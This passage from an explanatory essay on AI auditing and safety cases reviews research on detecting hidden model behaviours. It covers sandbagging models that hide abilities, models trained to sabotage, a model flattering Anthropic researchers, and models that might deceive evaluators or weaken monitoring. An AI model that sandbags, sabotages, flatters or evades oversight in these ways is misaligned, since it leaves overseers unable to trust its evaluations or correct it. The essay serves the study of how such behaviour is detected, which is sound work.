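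The two approaches therefore miss different things, but one investigator had trouble using both. Separate investigators might do better. If runs are independent, at least one of two agents without the Petri records would find the deference 46% of the time and the concern for animals nearly 100% of the time. If one of the two had the records, the figures would be 74% and 97%. Giving one agent the records would therefore make the pair much more likely to find the deference and slightly less likely to find the concern for animals.

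Even so, these results don't show whether a full mixture of evidence works best. Sheshadri and colleagues added one tool at a time, and none of the tools searched the training data, which had been so useful to Anthropic's agents. Behaviours that researchers implant through narrow fine-tuning may also be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training.

### When the evidence conflicts

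Auditors with several kinds of evidence can still reach the wrong conclusion. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models, some of which hid their abilities on certain tests, and another team tried to identify which ones did. The auditors studied transcripts, tried different prompts and measured the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly. When they could also train the models, they got two right.

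Taylor and colleagues report that the auditors faced contradictory evidence throughout. The builders had given the models odd but harmless behaviors, which made sound models look suspicious. In the first round, the auditors flagged all three sound models and missed a flawed one. This was a small game against opponents trying to fool the auditors, so it doesn't give an error rate for ordinary audits. But it shows that auditors need to know how often each sign of trouble appears in sound models.

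Auditors do better when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company but did not train them to hide it. A human working with an AI agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models.

Two kinds of evidence may also give an investigator the same information. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that read a model's activations, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. They first had an AI agent collect surprising behaviours from ordinary transcripts and rerun the model with edited prompts. In one case, a model made a coding error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names, so the agent changed the names and measured how often the error still occurred.

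Claude Opus 4.8 then read each transcript and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no more accurate with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The result held with other predictors and for two target models. The tools usually described both the behaviour and the suspected cause, which an attentive reader could already see in the transcript, but they almost never stated whether the suspected cause had produced the behaviour.

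Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of these behaviours were simple, and that the tools may be more useful for sophisticated ones, such as writing code to deceive a grader. They still consider the result discouraging, because Anthropic uses similar tools in its safety reports for new models. For instance, Anthropic might report that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. That finding is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought doing so was illegitimate, and the tools give limited evidence of that.

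### What auditors need to see

Developers decide how much of this evidence an outside auditor receives. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found that auditors of leading systems had mostly been limited to sending inputs and reading outputs. They argue that rigorous audits need white-box access, which covers the weights, activations and gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model. They also call for "outside-the-box" access to information such as code, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

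Auditors can learn more about an AI system when they can examine more than its outputs. With gradients, they can calculate which changes to an input are likely to cause a failure instead of guessing. Fine-tuning on a few examples can bring back dangerous abilities that safety training had only suppressed. Auditors who can see only the final output can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. People who searched widely used training datasets have found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked.

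White-box access might also help rule out a failure. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tells conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. Even if she finds no sign of this, the model may still do it in conversations she hasn't tested. Casper and colleagues suggest checking whether a classifier can tell from the model's activations which users have said they are conservative. If it can't, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to their politics. That would be stronger evidence than a set of conversations in which the problem didn't appear, although the classifier might have been too weak to find the information.

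Developers worry that auditors could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors work through an interface that runs their analyses without letting them copy the weights, or in secure rooms on the developer's premises. They note that international inspectors already visit nuclear facilities and that financial auditors handle confidential information under legal duties.

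*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Such access gives concrete evidence about the particular system, and the same methods work whatever is inside. The paper also says that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That claim is too strong, because a model may recognise a test and the deployed system may use a different harness.

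Text completion and prefilling both worked in the hidden-behaviour experiments, and neither requires access to the model's internals. This is some evidence against Casper and colleagues' argument. But both techniques give an auditor more control over the input than an ordinary chat window does. A developer could therefore make audits much more useful without releasing the model's weights.

Information about deployment can improve behavioural tests too. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Its tests became harder to distinguish from real use, with their score on this measure rising from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' cheating rate did not change significantly, so the less realistic tests had apparently not been misleading about cheating.

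### Permission without a full explanation

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) accepts that evidence from inside a model is valuable, but argues that it should not determine whether anyone may deploy the model. Hospitals let surgeons operate without knowing how their brains produce each decision, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. The paper proposes similar institutions for AI, with authorisation for particular uses of a model rather than for the model in general.

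Konrad and colleagues tie permission to a specific use because a model's skill can vary sharply between tasks that look alike. In an experiment they cite, consultants with AI did better on many tasks, but on one complex managerial task they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than those without it. They also argue that understanding a model doesn't guarantee control over it. In a clinical study, the rate at which researchers could detect hazard information inside a model was 53 points higher than the rate at which the model's answers reflected it.

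Konrad and colleagues propose a standard called Verification Coverage, which has six parts:

| Part | What a hospital would have to show |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the system's real use falls within the authorised task |
| Verifier strength | That somebody can check the outputs reliably |
| Monitoring maturity | That it can detect failures and changes in performance after release |
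| Accountability clarity | Which named person or organisation is responsible |
| Contestability | How patients can get reasons and appeal |
| Revocation readiness | What would trigger withdrawal, and who would decide |

Each part gets 1 if it is present and well enough documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

If the hospital had everything except a plan for withdrawing the system, its average score would be 5/6, or 83%. Its minimum score would be 0, so the hospital could not use the system until it had added the plan. With a minimum score of 1, an institution may only consider deployment, and it still has to judge the remaining risk.

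The standard would be stricter than current practice. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States. Only 62 of them (9%) had documents that included a prospective study for monitoring after release. Under Konrad and colleagues' rule, inadequate monitoring would be enough to block a device.

Their comparison with surgeons is limited because a surgeon with a dangerous habit harms only her own patients, while every copy of a model has the same hidden flaw, so many hospitals could have it at once. Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside a model may be the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective and is necessary wherever no other signal is reliable. That narrows their disagreement with Casper and colleagues, whose main concern is what auditors need to find problems. Even if an auditor looks inside the model for a hidden objective,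 the hospital still has to show who will monitor the letters.

### Turning evidence into an argument

A hospital or developer also has to explain how its evidence supports its conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced models should also be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

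Suppose the hospital wants to show that very few dangerous mistakes will reach patients. In a trial, one letter in 1,000 contained such a mistake. In a separate exercise, nurses caught 90% of the mistakes that managers had planted in letters. The hospital multiplies 1/1,000 by the 10% that the nurses missed and concludes that 100 letters in a million will reach patients with a dangerous mistake.

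The multiplication is valid only if nurses catch the model's mistakes as often as they catch the planted ones. If the model's mistakes sound more plausible and nurses catch only 40% of them, 600 dangerous letters in a million will get through. The argument that combines the two studies would then be wrong even if both studies were accurate. A good safety case would state this assumption so that somebody could test it, perhaps by giving the nurses letters with real mistakes from the trial.

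With advanced models, one important assumption is that the model has not undermined the evidence. In 2024, Anthropic sketched a safety case for a hypothetical model. Its developers could not rule out that it was able to cause a catastrophe, or that it could deliberately do badly on tests or weaken monitoring. Good test results would not be enough, because the developers would also need reasons to believe them.

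Anthropic's later report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 applies similar reasoning to a real model. The company considers how heavily its own staff use the model, whether the model has dangerous goals, how well it can deceive, and how well monitoring and security protect against sabotage. It concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible".

One premise of the argument is that the model is not deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence. The other parts depend heavily on this premise, because a sufficiently deceptive model could both pass the audits and evade the monitoring. The audits and the monitoring are therefore not fully independent reasons for confidence.

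For later models, Anthropic updates earlier assessments instead of starting again. Its system card covering Claude Opus 4.8, a report published with a new model, includes an update on alignment risk. The update starts with changes to the evidence, then considers specific ways the model could do harm, and ends with an overall assessment. The possible harms include undermining research at other AI developers and decisions in major governments. Listing them lets critics dispute one without rejecting the whole assessment.

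Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had already assessed as very low. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties.

Comparing a new model with one already assessed saves work and is reasonable when the two are similar, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment. Small increases in risk can also add up. If each of ten successive models were 10% riskier than the one before, every comparison would look reassuring, but the last model would carry about 2.6 times the original risk.

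Developers can also use such arguments before a model is finished. In August 2026, OpenAI described pausing one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller runs. Using small runs to justify a large one assumes that safeguards that work on smaller models will keep working as capabilities grow, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

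### Who checks the argument?

The developer usually gathers the evidence, combines it and announces the conclusion. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an independent critique, calls the card thorough and honest about its limits but finds some of its verdicts more confident than the methods warrant. One concern is that most of the AI evaluators came from the same family as the model they were judging. The evaluators may agree because they share assumptions, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

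Three simple checks would help. Karvonen and colleagues suggest separating what an investigator could see in the transcript from what only the internal tools revealed, which would show how much the tools added. Konrad and colleagues want independent reviewers to report their disagreements instead of averaging them away. A reviewer could also remove one piece of evidence at a time and check whether the conclusion still holds.

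Researchers could also test the judgement itself. They could give assessors complete files on many models, some with known flaws, and ask how likely each model is to be flawed. If the assessors are well calibrated, about 5% of the models they give a 5% chance of being flawed will have a flaw. Very small risks would be hard to check this way. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of approved models are flawed, researchers would need, by the rule of three, about 300 approved models with no flaw in any of them. Nobody has that many realistic examples, so a verdict of "very low" risk still depends a good deal on judgement.

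The same experiment could measure whether different methods miss different flawed models. Suppose, as before, that 5% of models are flawed, and that behavioural tests and internal analysis each miss half of the flawed ones. A model that passes the tests then has a 2.6% chance of being flawed. If the two methods' misses are unrelated, passing internal analysis as well lowers that chance to 1.3%. But if internal analysis misses 90% of the flawed models that the tests missed, the chance falls only to 2.3%.

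The model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers shows why auditors should measure this overlap. Ordinary chat rarely exposed the behaviour, and none of the internal tools helped. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator user sampling with a helper, the target model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession. Chat and internal analysis are different kinds of evidence, but here they missed the same behaviour, which another behavioural method found.
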